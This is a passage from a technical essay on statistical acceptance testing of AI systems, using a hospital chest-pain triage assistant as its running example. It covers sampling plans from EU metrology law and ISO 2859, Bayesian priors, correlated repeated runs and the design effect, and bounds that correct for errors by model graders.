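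The other objection is cost, which varies widely. Lee's 473 trials took 54 minutes on one graphics card and cost 63 cents. *AgentAssay* puts the cost of a complex AI agent run at $5 to $15. At that price, 1,693 trials would cost roughly $8,500 to $25,000, excluding pay for graders. Even the higher figure seems reasonable for a decision about chest pain on a telephone line that takes 100,000 calls a year.

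### A legal precedent for measuring instruments

EU law already contains a numerical criterion for statistical acceptance. *Directive 2014/32/EU* (European Parliament and Council, 2014), the Measuring Instruments Directive, covers products such as electricity meters, water meters and taximeters. Two of its procedures, modules F and F1, let the manufacturer choose whether a notified body tests every instrument or only a random sample from each lot.

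The Directive's two conditions for the sampling are a 95% probability of acceptance with "a non-conformity of less than 1 %" and a 5% probability of acceptance with a non-conformity of less than 7%. This means the sampling should usually accept lots with few defective instruments and reject those with many.

The wording was ambiguous. It could mean that a lot with 1% defective instruments must pass at least 95% of the time, which protects the manufacturer. It could also mean that only a lot with fewer than 1% defective may pass that often, so a lot at 1% must fail at least 5% of the time. WELMEC, a cooperation between Europe's legal metrology authorities, originally took the second, stricter reading. Its *Guide for generating sampling plans for statistical verification* (2018) therefore permitted a plan with 50 instruments and no failures, but warned that it carried a producer's risk of about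 40%.

Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021), in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1*, objected that this reading gave manufacturers no protection at all. They proposed treating the two conditions as a single hypothesis test that limits both risks to 5%. WELMEC (2023) adopted this interpretation in a revised guide, which its committee approved in May 2024, according to WELMEC's *Resolutions of Session B* (2024). The guide is advisory, but it states the conditions much more clearly:

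- A lot with 1% or fewer defective instruments must have at least a 95% chance of acceptance.
- A lot with 7% or more defective instruments must have at most a 5% chance of acceptance.

For very large lots, the smallest plan that meets both conditions tests 109 instruments and allows three failures. It rejects 2.4% of lots with 1% defective and accepts 4.85% of lots with 7% defective.

For defect rates between 1% and 7%, the conditions do not specify how often a lot should pass. Under the 109-instrument plan, a lot with 3% defective passes 59% of the time. In the terms used for the triage assistant, the tolerated failure rate is therefore 7%, because the law requires a pass to be unlikely only at that level. Using the same plan for requirement A would not enforce a limit of 1%.

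The form of the rule is a better model than its numbers. The hospital could name a failure rate that the test must nearly always reject and a lower one that it must nearly always accept. If these are 1% and 0.2%, and the risk of a wrong decision at each rate is limited to 5%, the smallest plan is 913 calls with at most four failures. Providers would then know in advance how good their assistant had to be. The history of the Directive also shows that such a rule needs careful wording, since a few unclear words left manufacturers facing a risk eight times as high as they might have expected.

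### ISO 2859 and the burden of proof

The 2018 guide took its plans from ISO 2859, the main international series of standards for sampling items that either conform or do not. *Conformity assessment of processes and lots in the framework of JCGM 106:2012* (Göb, Uhlig and Colson, 2021) traces the series to MIL-STD-105, a US military standard that arose in 1950 as a compromise between wartime army and navy schemes. It also notes that routine sampling of finished goods has declined in industry but survives where regulators require it, as in medicines, medical devices and food.

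A tester who takes a plan from these tables needs to know what the plan is for. Part 1 is for a buyer who receives a continuing series of lots. It is designed to raise the supplier's average quality over time, and may give weak protection against any one bad lot. Part 2 protects better against a single bad lot but can reject many good lots.

Part 4 looks more suitable for an AI provider's claims because it tests whether quality matches a declared level. Its current edition, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2020), advises against using Parts 1 to 3 for this purpose. But Part 4 reverses the burden of proof, because the tester presumes that the declaration is correct and looks for strong evidence against it.

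Demonstrating that a defect rate is no higher than declared takes a much larger sample than checking whether the data contradict the declaration. In one example, the declared level is 0.65% defective, and the plan tests 127 items and allows two failures. If the true rate were about 4.2%, which is 6.45 times the declared level, the sample would still fail to contradict the declaration one time in ten. To demonstrate a rate of 0.65% or less at 95% confidence with two failures, a tester would need about 970 items.

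ISO advises users to report a favourable result only as a failure to find strong evidence of nonconformance in a limited sample. Certifying that "the failure rate is at most 0.65%" would go far beyond what the test had shown. For requirement A, where a mistake could lead to a caller's death, the provider should have to prove that the assistant is good enough.

### From a lot to an endless process

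Acceptance sampling usually deals with a finite lot. If a lot contains 258 meters, each one the inspector removes changes the composition of the rest, so the number of defective meters in the sample follows the hypergeometric distribution instead of the binomial. Small lots therefore need fewer tests, and an inspector who wants certainty can test every meter. For a lot of 258, Klauenberg and colleagues meet both conditions of the Directive with 57 meters and one permitted failure, instead of 109 meters and three failures.

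A language model can produce an unlimited number of answers, so the tester samples from a process. The failure rate is then a probability rather than a count of bad items, and no amount of testing can establish it with certainty. The binomial distribution fits this case well. ISO's *Sampling-based conformity assessment*, a draft technical report, makes the same point and explicitly includes AI systems that classify objects. It treats each object and its assigned class together as one item, which conforms if the class is correct.

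The number of future calls does not affect the sample size. A plan with 913 test calls gives the same assurance about the failure rate whether the line takes 2,000 chest-pain calls a year or two million. The number of people harmed does depend on call volume, so the hospital took it into account when it set the limit.

Even when the failure rate is known, the number of failures varies by chance. If the assistant has a 1% chance of misdirecting each chest-pain call and handles 2,000 such calls a year, it will misdirect 20 a year on average, but anywhere from 12 to 29 in about 95% of years. A year with 25 failures would therefore not show that the test had been wrong.

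The step from a lot to a process also removes two safeguards:

- Defective meters found in the sample are not approved, even if the rest of the lot passes. The hospital cannot take a bad answer out of a language model in the same way, because whatever produced it remains in the system.
- A lot already exists when the inspector draws the sample, and the manufacturer must make it homogeneous. A process can change the next day, so the result holds only for a frozen configuration and a stable mixture of uses.

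### Results close to the limit

So far, a test that does not end in a pass has counted as a rejection. But 12 failures in 400 trials do not show that the failure rate is above 5%. They only leave that possibility open. Under the three-verdict rule described earlier, which uses the whole confidence interval, the 400-trial plan works as follows:

| Failures in 400 trials | Verdict |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | Pass |
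| 12 to 29 | No verdict |
| 30 or more | Fail |

An assistant with a true rate of exactly 5% would get an inconclusive result 96% of the time. The difference between an inconclusive result and a failure matters to the provider, since "not shown to be good enough" is a much milder finding than "shown to be bad". It should make no difference to callers, because the limit on false acceptance would no longer hold if the hospital opened the line after an inconclusive result.

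More trials can resolve an inconclusive result, but only if the tester planned for them in advance. The 2018 WELMEC guide includes two-stage plans for this. In one, the inspector tests 80 instruments, accepts the lot if none fails, rejects it if three or more fail, and otherwise tests another 80. The lot then passes if there are no more than three failures in total. A later section covers the separate practice of adding trials until the result looks good.

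The tester also has to choose the type of interval before seeing the data, because a provider who could choose it afterwards would pick one that gives a pass. *AgentAssay* mainly uses the Wilson interval, an approximation that is usually narrower than the exact Clopper-Pearson interval. Suppose an agent succeeds in 180 of 200 trials and the required rate is 85%. The Wilson interval lies wholly above 85%, so the agent passes. The exact interval starts at 84.98%, so under that method the same result would be inconclusive.

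The gap between the limit and the highest passing result works like a guard band in measurement, where a common rule is to accept an item only if the reading plus its uncertainty is below the limit. The 400-trial plan allows for sampling uncertainty in the same way, by requiring a measured rate of no more than 2.75% against a limit of 5%. With 2,000 trials, the highest passing rate rises to 4%. A provider can therefore narrow the guard band by running more trials, without relaxing the limit.

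### What 95% confidence does not mean

The confidence level does not give the share of accepted systems that are good, because this also depends on which systems providers submit.

Suppose 100 vendors each submit an assistant that misdirects 1.1% of chest-pain calls, and each assistant takes the 299-call test. About four will pass, and all of those passes will be mistakes. If each assistant misdirects 0.1% of calls instead, about 74 will pass the same test at the same confidence level, and all of those passes will be correct.

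After 299 calls without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1%, whether the true rate is 0.9% or one in a million. The bound is therefore not an estimate of the failure rate, and a hospital that reported it as one could overstate the rate by a factor of thousands. The 95% confidence level also does not mean that the assistant handles 95% of calls correctly.

### Bayesian plans with two priors

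The hospital's board will probably want to know how likely the assistant it just accepted is to be too dangerous. Answering this requires a prior, a statement of how likely various failure rates seemed before the test. Bayes' theorem then combines the prior with the test results.

*Acceptance Sampling Plans Based on Conformance Probability* (2024) shows how much the prior matters. Its example plan accepts 95% of good lots and 25% of bad ones. If one lot in five is bad before testing, 6.2% of accepted lots will be bad. If only one in 25 is bad, the figure falls to 1.1%. The prior also affects the supplier, because in the second case 61.5% of rejected lots are good.

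Statisticians often use a beta distribution as the prior for a failure rate because it is simple to update. If the prior has parameters a and b, the posterior after x failures in n trials has parameters a + x and b + n − x. With a = 1 and no failures, the posterior probability that the true rate exceeds p₀ is (1 − p₀)^(b + n).

Suppose the hospital wants to be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1%. If it starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely (a = b = 1), it needs 298 clean calls, almost the same number as in the classical plan. A vendor who starts with b = 200 already believes there is only a 13% chance that the rate exceeds 1%, so it needs 99 clean calls, 199 fewer than the hospital.

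The usual objection to Bayesian plans is that whoever chooses the prior can largely determine the result. The 2024 proposal addresses this by giving the producer and the consumer separate priors and using both to design the plan. Göb and colleagues argue that a prior should come from past inspection data or, if there are none, from a structured process for eliciting expert opinion. They also see classical and Bayesian risks as complementary. Classical risks help in designing a test, before anyone knows the result, while Bayesian risks help in interpreting the result.

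Past data are a less reliable guide for language models than for meters. A factory may make the same meter for years, but a vendor's new model can be worse than the old one, and Kopka and colleagues found no overall improvement across 22 successive ChatGPT models. The ISO draft partly addresses this by giving older data less weight, but someone still has to choose the weights. For requirement A, the outside body would do better to base the verdict on the classical bound, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the vendor. The board could then use a Bayesian calculation, with its own sceptical prior, to judge how far to trust a pass.

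## Repeated answers and related prompts

The sampling plans in the previous section require independent trials, but 1,000 responses from a language model are rarely all independent. The outside body could produce 1,000 responses by writing only 200 test calls and playing each one five times. But if the assistant mishandles a call because the caller says "tightness" instead of "pain", it will probably make the same mistake on the other four runs, so the repeats add little information. A similar problem arises when a tester writes ten calls by changing the name and age in one template.

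Repeating calls can badly weaken a test. Under the plan with 913 calls and at most four failures, an assistant that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of passing. If the tester instead runs 183 calls five times each, for 915 responses, and answers to the same call are strongly correlated (0.75 on a scale explained below), the same assistant has about a 22% chance of passing. A hospital that saw only "four failures in 915 trials" could not tell that the test was weaker.

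The tester therefore has to define the trial unit, or what counts as one trial. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that an expert who sends a model a hundred probes, each based on the last reply, has run one trial, because a second would have to start from scratch. For requirement A, the natural unit is a whole call, however many times the caller and the assistant speak.

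### Failing responses and failing prompts

The percentage of responses that fail can differ from the percentage of prompts that can produce a failure. For example, suppose two assistants are tested on the same 100 prompts. The first always fails on one prompt and never on the others, while the second has a 1% chance of failing on each prompt. Both have a failure rate of 1% per response, but only 1% of the prompts can make the first assistant fail, while all of them can make the second fail.

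An average score does not show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time or on different tasks from run to run. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on tests of 14 models with five runs per task, notes that developers can target the first kind of failure for repair but not the second.

The number of failing prompts also depends on how often the tester runs each one. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 prompts from a safety benchmark on two small models, five times each and then, in a separate test, 150 times each.

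| Model | Runs per prompt | Responses that failed | Prompts that failed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5 | 7.50% | 771 (13.5%) |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 150 | 7.54% | 1,554 (27.3%) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 5 | 0.63% | 84 (1.5%) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 150 | 0.63% | 290 (5.1%) |

The failure rate per response barely changed, while the number of failing prompts doubled for one model and more than tripled for the other. A prompt that fails 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing all of 5 runs, but only a 5% chance of passing all of 150. More runs would presumably find more failing prompts, so "the share of prompts that can fail" has no fixed value, and a tester who wants to set a limit on that share has to specify the number of runs. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools, does this with Fail@k, which counts a test case as failed if any of its k runs ends unsafely. Fail@k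 rose for every model as k increased.

Testers can estimate such figures without doing all the runs. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita, 2026) uses a few runs per task to fit a distribution of success rates across the tasks, then calculates how often a model would succeed on all of, say, 60 runs of a task. With five runs per task on 3,600 science questions, the method's average error on two 60-run measures was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points when each task's observed success rate was treated as its true rate. With only 30 mathematics tasks, the method's error was 4.8 points, so it still needs many different tasks.

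Most users need the failure rate per response. A caller with chest pain rings once and gets one answer, so whether the hospital keeps its promise to misdirect no more than two callers in danger a year depends on how often such answers fail. A regulator enforcing a limit on harm to callers needs the same rate.

Deliberate misuse is different, because someone who wants a harmful answer can keep asking. A prompt that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts. A regulator concerned about misuse should limit the share of prompts that produce a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts.

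### Experiments with repeated runs

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures, and another model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. For 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model, the 20 answers did not all receive the same label.

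For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run agreed with the majority of the 20 runs 92.5% of the time. This figure combines runs at four temperatures, but a deployed system normally uses one. At a fixed temperature, a single run agreed with the majority of five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. These figures are slightly too high because the single run is one of the five.

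The choice of labels also affects the result. On average across the four models, 24.9% of requests changed label. This fell to 11.4% when partial help counted as a refusal and to 17.8% when it counted as compliance. Some of the remaining changes came from the grader, which occasionally gave identical answers different labels. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable category, and requests about self-harm were the most stable. Larsen suggests that models are least consistent where it is unclear what counts as harm.

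Larsen's conclusion that testing each prompt once is not enough for a reliable safety assessment is right when the purpose is to classify individual prompts. An acceptance test, however, needs the overall failure rate, where errors on individual prompts tend to cancel out. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), between 1.0% and 4.3% of verdicts changed when the same tests were repeated at temperature zero, but the changes nearly cancelled out. The majority verdict from 20 runs is also a poor standard for safety, because a model that complies with a harmful request in eight of the 20 runs still counts as refusing it.

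In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) borrowed an idea from electronics, where engineers expose components to heat and vibration to reveal faults sooner. Broadwater ran about 90 safety prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, on four models, first three times each and then 100 times each at temperature zero. After three runs, the models scored between about 0.77 and 0.99 out of 1. After 100 runs, every model had fewer prompts without a failure. Gemma 3n E4B gave harmful answers 5.4% of the time, and GPT-OSS-20B did so 1.3% of the time.

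Those percentages come from 9,000 responses per model, but only 90 prompts. If a model always gave the same kind of answer to the same prompt, the correct margin of error would be ten times as wide as for 9,000 independent trials. Broadwater found that the estimates stabilised after 20 to 50 runs per prompt, but they measure the failure rate only for those 90 prompts. The number of prompts is also uncertain. A shorter version of the paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), gives about 225, but 90 fits better with 9,000 responses at 100 per prompt.

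### The Claude 2 model card

Information is lost when the trial unit is unclear, as in Anthropic's 2023 model card (a public summary of a model's design and tests) for Claude 2, which it has long since replaced. According to Kaur, Anthropic tried 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model's response was judged more harmful than a standard refusal. It had drawn five responses for each prompt, 1,640 in all.

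The failure rate per prompt is 4 out of 328, or 1.2%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual responses, however, and these figures don't give the exact failure rate per response. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the four prompts produced between four and 20 harmful responses, which gives a rate between 0.24% and 1.22%. A regulator with a limit of 1% of responses could not tell whether the model's measured rate exceeded it, even before allowing for sampling error.

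The range is far wider if a prompt was flagged only when most of its five responses were harmful. Each of the other 324 prompts could then have had up to two harmful responses without being flagged, so the true number of harmful responses could be anywhere from 12 to 668. The upper end is implausible, but the published count does not rule it out.

The card also omits the correlation between responses. It reports that one flagged prompt disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which suggests correlation but doesn't measure it. Anthropic could have filled all these gaps by publishing the number of harmful responses to each prompt. Kaur's preliminary review of nine public documents from AI developers suggests that the problem persisted after Claude 2. Only one result in those documents included exact counts of both failures and trials, and none included the information needed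 to account for correlation.

### The design effect

Statisticians who survey households or school classes have long dealt with the same problem, and they correct for it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster, such as five answers to one prompt or ten prompts from one template. The intra-cluster correlation, ρ, is 0 if trials in the same cluster are no more alike than trials in different clusters, and 1 if trials in the same cluster always have the same outcome. With n independent trials, the variance of the measured failure rate is p(1 − p)/n. Clustering multiplies this variance by the design effect, because each trial partly repeats the m − 1 others in its cluster. Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent trials that would be equally informative.

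Repeated answers to the same prompt are correlated because prompts differ in how likely the model is to answer them correctly. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) describes a benchmark as a two-level process in which each prompt has its own probability of a correct answer and each response is a random draw with that probability. If nearly all these probabilities are close to 0 or 1, the correlation ρ is high and a second answer is mostly redundant.

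*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured this on 99 coding problems, with 16 models and five runs per problem. The median correlation was 0.74 with detailed instructions and 0.77 with minimal ones. At a correlation of 0.75, five answers to each of 200 prompts have a design effect of 4, so the 1,000 responses are equivalent to 250 independent trials. Unlimited repeats would raise the equivalent number only to 267 (200 divided by 0.75). Coding may be an extreme case, since a model often either can or can't solve a given problem, so the hospital should measure the correlation for its own assistant.

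Related prompts cause the same difficulty. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) found that models' results on different prompts were correlated, partly because the prompts had similar meanings. They also found that allowing for these correlations could change which model ranked higher.

Suppose a tester makes 400 prompts from 40 templates, ten from each, and results within a template are weakly correlated, at 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 400 prompts give about as much information as 210 independent trials.

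### From effective sample size to a bound

Kaur advises against putting 210 into the exact binomial formula from the previous section. That formula requires whole numbers of real trials, and the adjustment would turn four failures in 400 into 2.1 failures in 210.5. The design effect also corrects only the variance, while the bound after a test with almost no failures depends on the probability of seeing so few.

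A beta-binomial model calculates that probability directly. It gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with these parameters:

α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ

The average failure rate is then p and the correlation within a template is ρ. The probability that all m prompts from one template succeed is:

[β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + m − 1)/(α + β + m − 1)]

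With a failure rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1, α is 0.09 and β is 8.91, and ten prompts from one template all succeed 93.2% of the time. The probability that all 40 templates produce no failures is 0.932 to the power of 40, or 6.0%. Assuming 400 independent trials would give 1.8%, and using 210 trials would give 12%.

The table gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after 400 prompts without a failure.

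| Correlation within a template | Effective sample size | Bound from the effective sample size | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0.75% | 0.75% |
| 0.1 | 211 | 1.41% | 1.07% |
| 0.5 | 73 | 4.0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

In this example the shortcut is too strict, so a provider would have to pay for more prompts than necessary. Ignoring the correlation is more dangerous, because the assistant would pass the hospital's 1% limit with a bound of 0.75% when the correct bound is just above 1%.

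The beta-binomial model has a serious weakness because its bound depends heavily on ρ, and a test without failures gives no information about whether failures cluster. The tester therefore has to take ρ from earlier data or choose a pessimistic value before the test. Using only one prompt from each template avoids the problem.

### NIST AI 800-3

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, NIST AI 800-3, February 2026) distinguishes two quantities that people often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is its performance on all the questions that could have been in the test, of which the actual ones are a sample.

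Wang calls the scatter among answers to one question "prediction noise". It is the only noise that affects benchmark accuracy, while generalised accuracy is also affected by data noise, which comes from the choice of questions.

The report recommends generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences but rare in AI testing. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer are the sum of two terms:

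log[p / (1 − p)] = the model's ability + the easiness of the question

The tester treats each question's easiness as a random draw from a normal distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution. This separates variation between questions from inconsistency between repeated answers to the same question.

Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 leading models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, the intervals on GPQA-Diamond were wider for generalised accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population, so the higher scorer's lead might come from the choice of questions. The mixed model gave narrower intervals for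 generalised accuracy than simpler methods did, but it required extra assumptions.

Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to separate variation within a question from variation between questions. The models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. On the tables, they were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their performance varied more between questions. The reverse was true on the arguments. A tester with money for more trials would therefore gain more from new questions on the tables than on the arguments, where repeats are more useful.

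An acceptance test for the triage assistant needs to measure generalised accuracy, because future callers will not repeat the test calls. Benchmark accuracy would be enough only if the requirement were limited to a fixed list of cases. Even generalised accuracy covers only questions similar to those in the test, and a later section discusses whether the test questions resemble real use.

The mixed model is less suitable for the verdict. At a failure rate near 1%, most calls would show no failures, so the result would depend strongly on the assumed shape of the distribution. The hospital could use the model to plan the test and find difficult kinds of call, and use a method with fewer assumptions for the verdict.

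### Dividing a fixed budget

Repeats are worth buying only when they are much cheaper than new prompts. Let c₁ be the cost of preparing a new prompt and c₂ the cost of running and grading one answer. The standard result for cluster samples gives the best number of answers per prompt:

m = √[(c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

Suppose the outside body has $6,000, a new test call costs $12 to write and check, each answer costs $1, and the correlation between answers to the same call is 0.75. The formula gives two answers per call.

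| Answers per call | Different calls | Responses | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 461 | 461 | 461 |
| 2 | 428 | 856 | 489 |
| 5 | 352 | 1,760 | 440 |
| 10 | 272 | 2,720 | 351 |

Ten answers per call produce almost six times as many responses as one answer per call, but about a quarter less information. A second answer adds only 6% more information, and the tester would have to give up the exact binomial plan to use it. At a correlation of 0.1, the best number of answers per call would be about ten, so a tester who doesn't know the correlation should measure it in a small pilot.

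For most acceptance tests, it is sensible to collect as many unrelated prompts as the sampling plan requires, run each one once, and run repeats only if money is left over. For requirement A, this means 913 separately drawn calls. If the hospital can't obtain that many, it should choose the number of repeats with the formula and calculate the bound with a beta-binomial model.

The remaining money is best spent on prompts that seem likely to fail. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a program on the wording and meaning of their prompts and the results of the first five runs, then used it to rank the prompts that had not yet failed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25% of the prompts that later failed in the 150-run test for Qwen and 19% for Gemma, compared with 10% for a random choice. Picking prompts similar to those that had already failed worked nearly as well. The tester must keep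 these extra runs out of the measured failure rate, because prompts chosen as likely to fail would inflate it.

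## Defining a failure and allowing for grading errors

The sampling plans above assume that the tester counts failures accurately. This requires a written definition of failure that covers borderline cases, and a grader that applies it correctly. In a large test, the grader is usually another language model, and its mistakes can distort the result more than sampling error does.

### From a requirement to a countable event

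For requirement A, software can read from the call log whether a call went to the emergency line. Deciding which callers "describe chest pain" is harder. Suppose a woman rings to move a physiotherapy appointment and mentions that her chest has felt tight since the morning. She did not ring about the tightness or call it pain, so one tester might count her call and another might leave it out.

This choice can decide whether the assistant passes. Suppose one chest-pain caller in ten mentions the symptom only in passing, and the assistant misdirects 8% of those callers and 0.3% of the rest. Its failure rate is 1.07%, above the hospital's limit of 1%, if the tester includes the callers who mention it in passing, and 0.3% if the tester excludes them.

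The hospital should count them, because a passing mention can still be a heart attack. Its definition could have three parts, with time limits that its doctors would have to choose:

- A call is a trial if the caller reports pain, pressure or tightness in the chest within the past 24 hours, whatever the reason for the call.
- The trial is a failure if the assistant has not transferred the caller to the emergency line within two minutes of the first mention. It may ask questions in that time.
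- If the caller hangs up within the two minutes, the tester replaces the call and reports how often this happened.

Failures also differ in severity. A nurse who receives a misdirected caller may notice the error, but no clinician has that chance if the caller is told to rest at home. The hospital could count both failures towards the 1% limit and set a stricter limit for misdirected calls that never reach a clinician.

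The same set of answers can produce very different failure rates depending on the definition of failure, and a vendor could truthfully advertise any of them. In the first round of the respiratory study by Xiao and colleagues, 12.0% of ChatGPT-5.5's answers were not clinically acceptable, 4.7% recommended too little care and 3.3% contained a major safety error.

The tester counts needless transfers separately, against the 3.7% limit. Recommending more care than a case needs can be a common error. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool did this in 64.8% of clear non-urgent cases, mostly by one level.

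Testers need a rule for grading borderline cases before the test starts. The researchers who tested ChatGPT Health marked half of their vignettes as "edge" cases, in which two neighbouring levels of care were reasonable, and set the lowest safe level for each. Only 0.6% of the answers to these cases fell below that level. However, when both urgent and emergency care were acceptable, the tool chose the less urgent option 72.7% of the time, and all of those answers count as safe under this rule.

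Xiao and colleagues also fixed a range of acceptable answers for each question before collecting any responses. Two doctors then graded each answer without knowing which model had produced it, and a third settled certain disagreements. The panel dropped questions for which it could not agree on a standard. Dropping them makes grading more reliable, but it removes the cases where competent people disagree about the right response. A later section discusses those cases.

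### Why large tests need model graders

People could grade the 913 calls in the plan for requirement A. At three minutes a call, one grader would need about 46 hours. If the hospital wanted separate results for 20 groups of callers, using the same plan for each group would take over 900 hours, and the hospital would have to repeat the work for each new version of the assistant.

A model can grade thousands of calls in an afternoon, but it misses some real failures and wrongly flags some acceptable responses. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real failures that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable responses that it flags.

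When failures are rare, even a small false-positive rate can make the measured failure rate much too high. If a grader catches 90% of failures but also flags 2% of acceptable responses, and the assistant fails 1% of the time, the grader agrees with people on about 98% of responses. Yet it flags 2.88% of them, almost three times the true failure rate. A lenient grader makes the failure rate look too low. If it catches only half of the failures and raises no false alarms, an assistant that fails 1.8% of the time appears to fail 0.9% of the time and to meet the limit.

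High agreement with people is a poor reason to trust raw machine grades. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, simulated tests that compare systems using such grades. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that did not exist was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". Arawjo advises researchers never to run statistical tests directly on raw machine grades.

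### The corrected threshold

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the basic hypothesis test to an imperfect grader. In its notation, α is the tolerated failure rate (p₀ in the earlier formulas) and ζ is the error level.

Let R be the true failure rate. A flagged response is either a real failure that the grader caught, with probability R × TPR, or an acceptable response that it flagged by mistake, with probability (1 − R) × FPR. The expected share of flagged responses is the sum of the two:

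R_J = R × TPR + (1 − R) × FPR = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × R

If the grader flags failures more often than acceptable responses, R_J rises whenever R rises. The true failure rate is therefore at or above α exactly when the flagged share is at or above a corrected threshold:

α' = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × α

The tester does not know the two error rates and has to estimate them from responses that people have also graded. Those estimates add uncertainty, so the assistant passes only if the flagged share is below a stricter critical value. At an error level of 5%, it is:

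c' = α' − 1.645 × √[α'(1 − α')/n_J + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀]

Here n_J is the number of machine-graded responses, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of responses that people labelled as failing and acceptable, respectively. The first term under the root accounts for sampling error in the large machine-graded sample, and the other two account for uncertainty in the TPR and the FPR.

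The procedure has four steps:

1. People label a small calibration set, and the model grades the same responses.
2. The tester estimates the TPR and FPR from the two sets of grades and calculates α' and c'.
3. The model grades the large test set.
4. The assistant passes if the share of flagged responses is below c'.

The tester must choose the grader using data other than the calibration set, because trying several graders on that set and keeping the one that looks best would raise the risk of false acceptance.

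Feng and colleagues call this a finite-sample guarantee, but it is approximate, because their theorem limits false acceptance to ζ plus a remainder that shrinks as the samples grow. They acknowledge that it may be less accurate when failures are rare, the case that matters for requirement A.

### What the experiments found

Feng and colleagues tried the method on three public data sets with human labels. On two of them, Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, small models classified online comments as toxic or hateful, and a failure was a wrong classification. On the third, SafeRLHF, a failure was an unsafe answer from the model Alpaca-7B. The graders were models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Each experiment consisted of 1,000 repeated tests on fresh samples.

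The method kept the false acceptance rate at about 5%. With a good grader, it rejected far fewer sound systems than a test using only the human labels, but with a poor grader it could reject more. In a simulation with a limit of 25%, 100 human labels and a grader with a true positive rate of 95%, the method did much better than human labels alone when the grader's false positive rate was 5%, but lost this advantage when that rate reached 50%.

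They also compared the test with an "oracle" version, in which the tester knows the grader's error rates exactly. The oracle always did better, and with a large enough machine-graded sample it would almost never reject a sound system. The real test cannot match this because more machine grading does not improve the estimates of the grader's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR).

In one run, an unlucky calibration sample led to a classifier passing when it should not have. The classifier was wrong 41% of the time, against a limit of 30%. In a calibration set of only 25 comments, the grader's FPR appeared to be 53%, far above its real rate, so the tester would have attributed most of the flags to false alarms. A test on the same 25 human labels correctly did not pass the classifier.

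These experiments are weak evidence about a 1% limit. The systems were small and often wrong, so the tests mostly concerned failure rates far above what a hospital would accept.

### A worked example at a limit of 1%

Suppose the outside body has 10,000 machine-graded responses and a tolerated failure rate of 1%. People have labelled 50 failing responses, of which the grader caught 45 (a TPR of 90%), and 500 acceptable ones, of which it wrongly flagged 10 (an FPR of 2%). The corrected threshold is:

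α' = 0.02 + 0.88 × 0.01 = 2.88%

The three terms under the root are 0.0000028, 0.0000002 and 0.0000384, and the root of their sum is 0.64%. The critical value is therefore 2.88% − 1.645 × 0.64% = 1.82%, so the assistant passes only if it receives fewer than about 182 flags.

An assistant that never fails would average 200 flags, all of them false alarms. If the tester repeated the whole exercise many times, including the calibration, they would reject this assistant about two times in three.

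Uncertainty in the FPR accounts for 93% of the variance, so even unlimited machine grading would raise the critical value only to 1.86%, below the 2% that a perfect assistant averages. The tester has three better ways to repair the test.

The first is to label more acceptable responses. About 750 would give a perfect assistant an even chance of passing, and 5,000 would raise the critical value to 2.45%. But 5,000 human labels would be better used on a random sample of responses, ignoring the machine grades. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass that test about 99% of the time, compared with 52% for the corrected test.

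Another fix is to use a grader that raises fewer false alarms. With an FPR of 0.1% and the original 550 labels, an assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass well over 90% of the time. Feng and colleagues got better error rates on Jigsaw by counting a response as a failure only when two graders with different instructions both flagged it.

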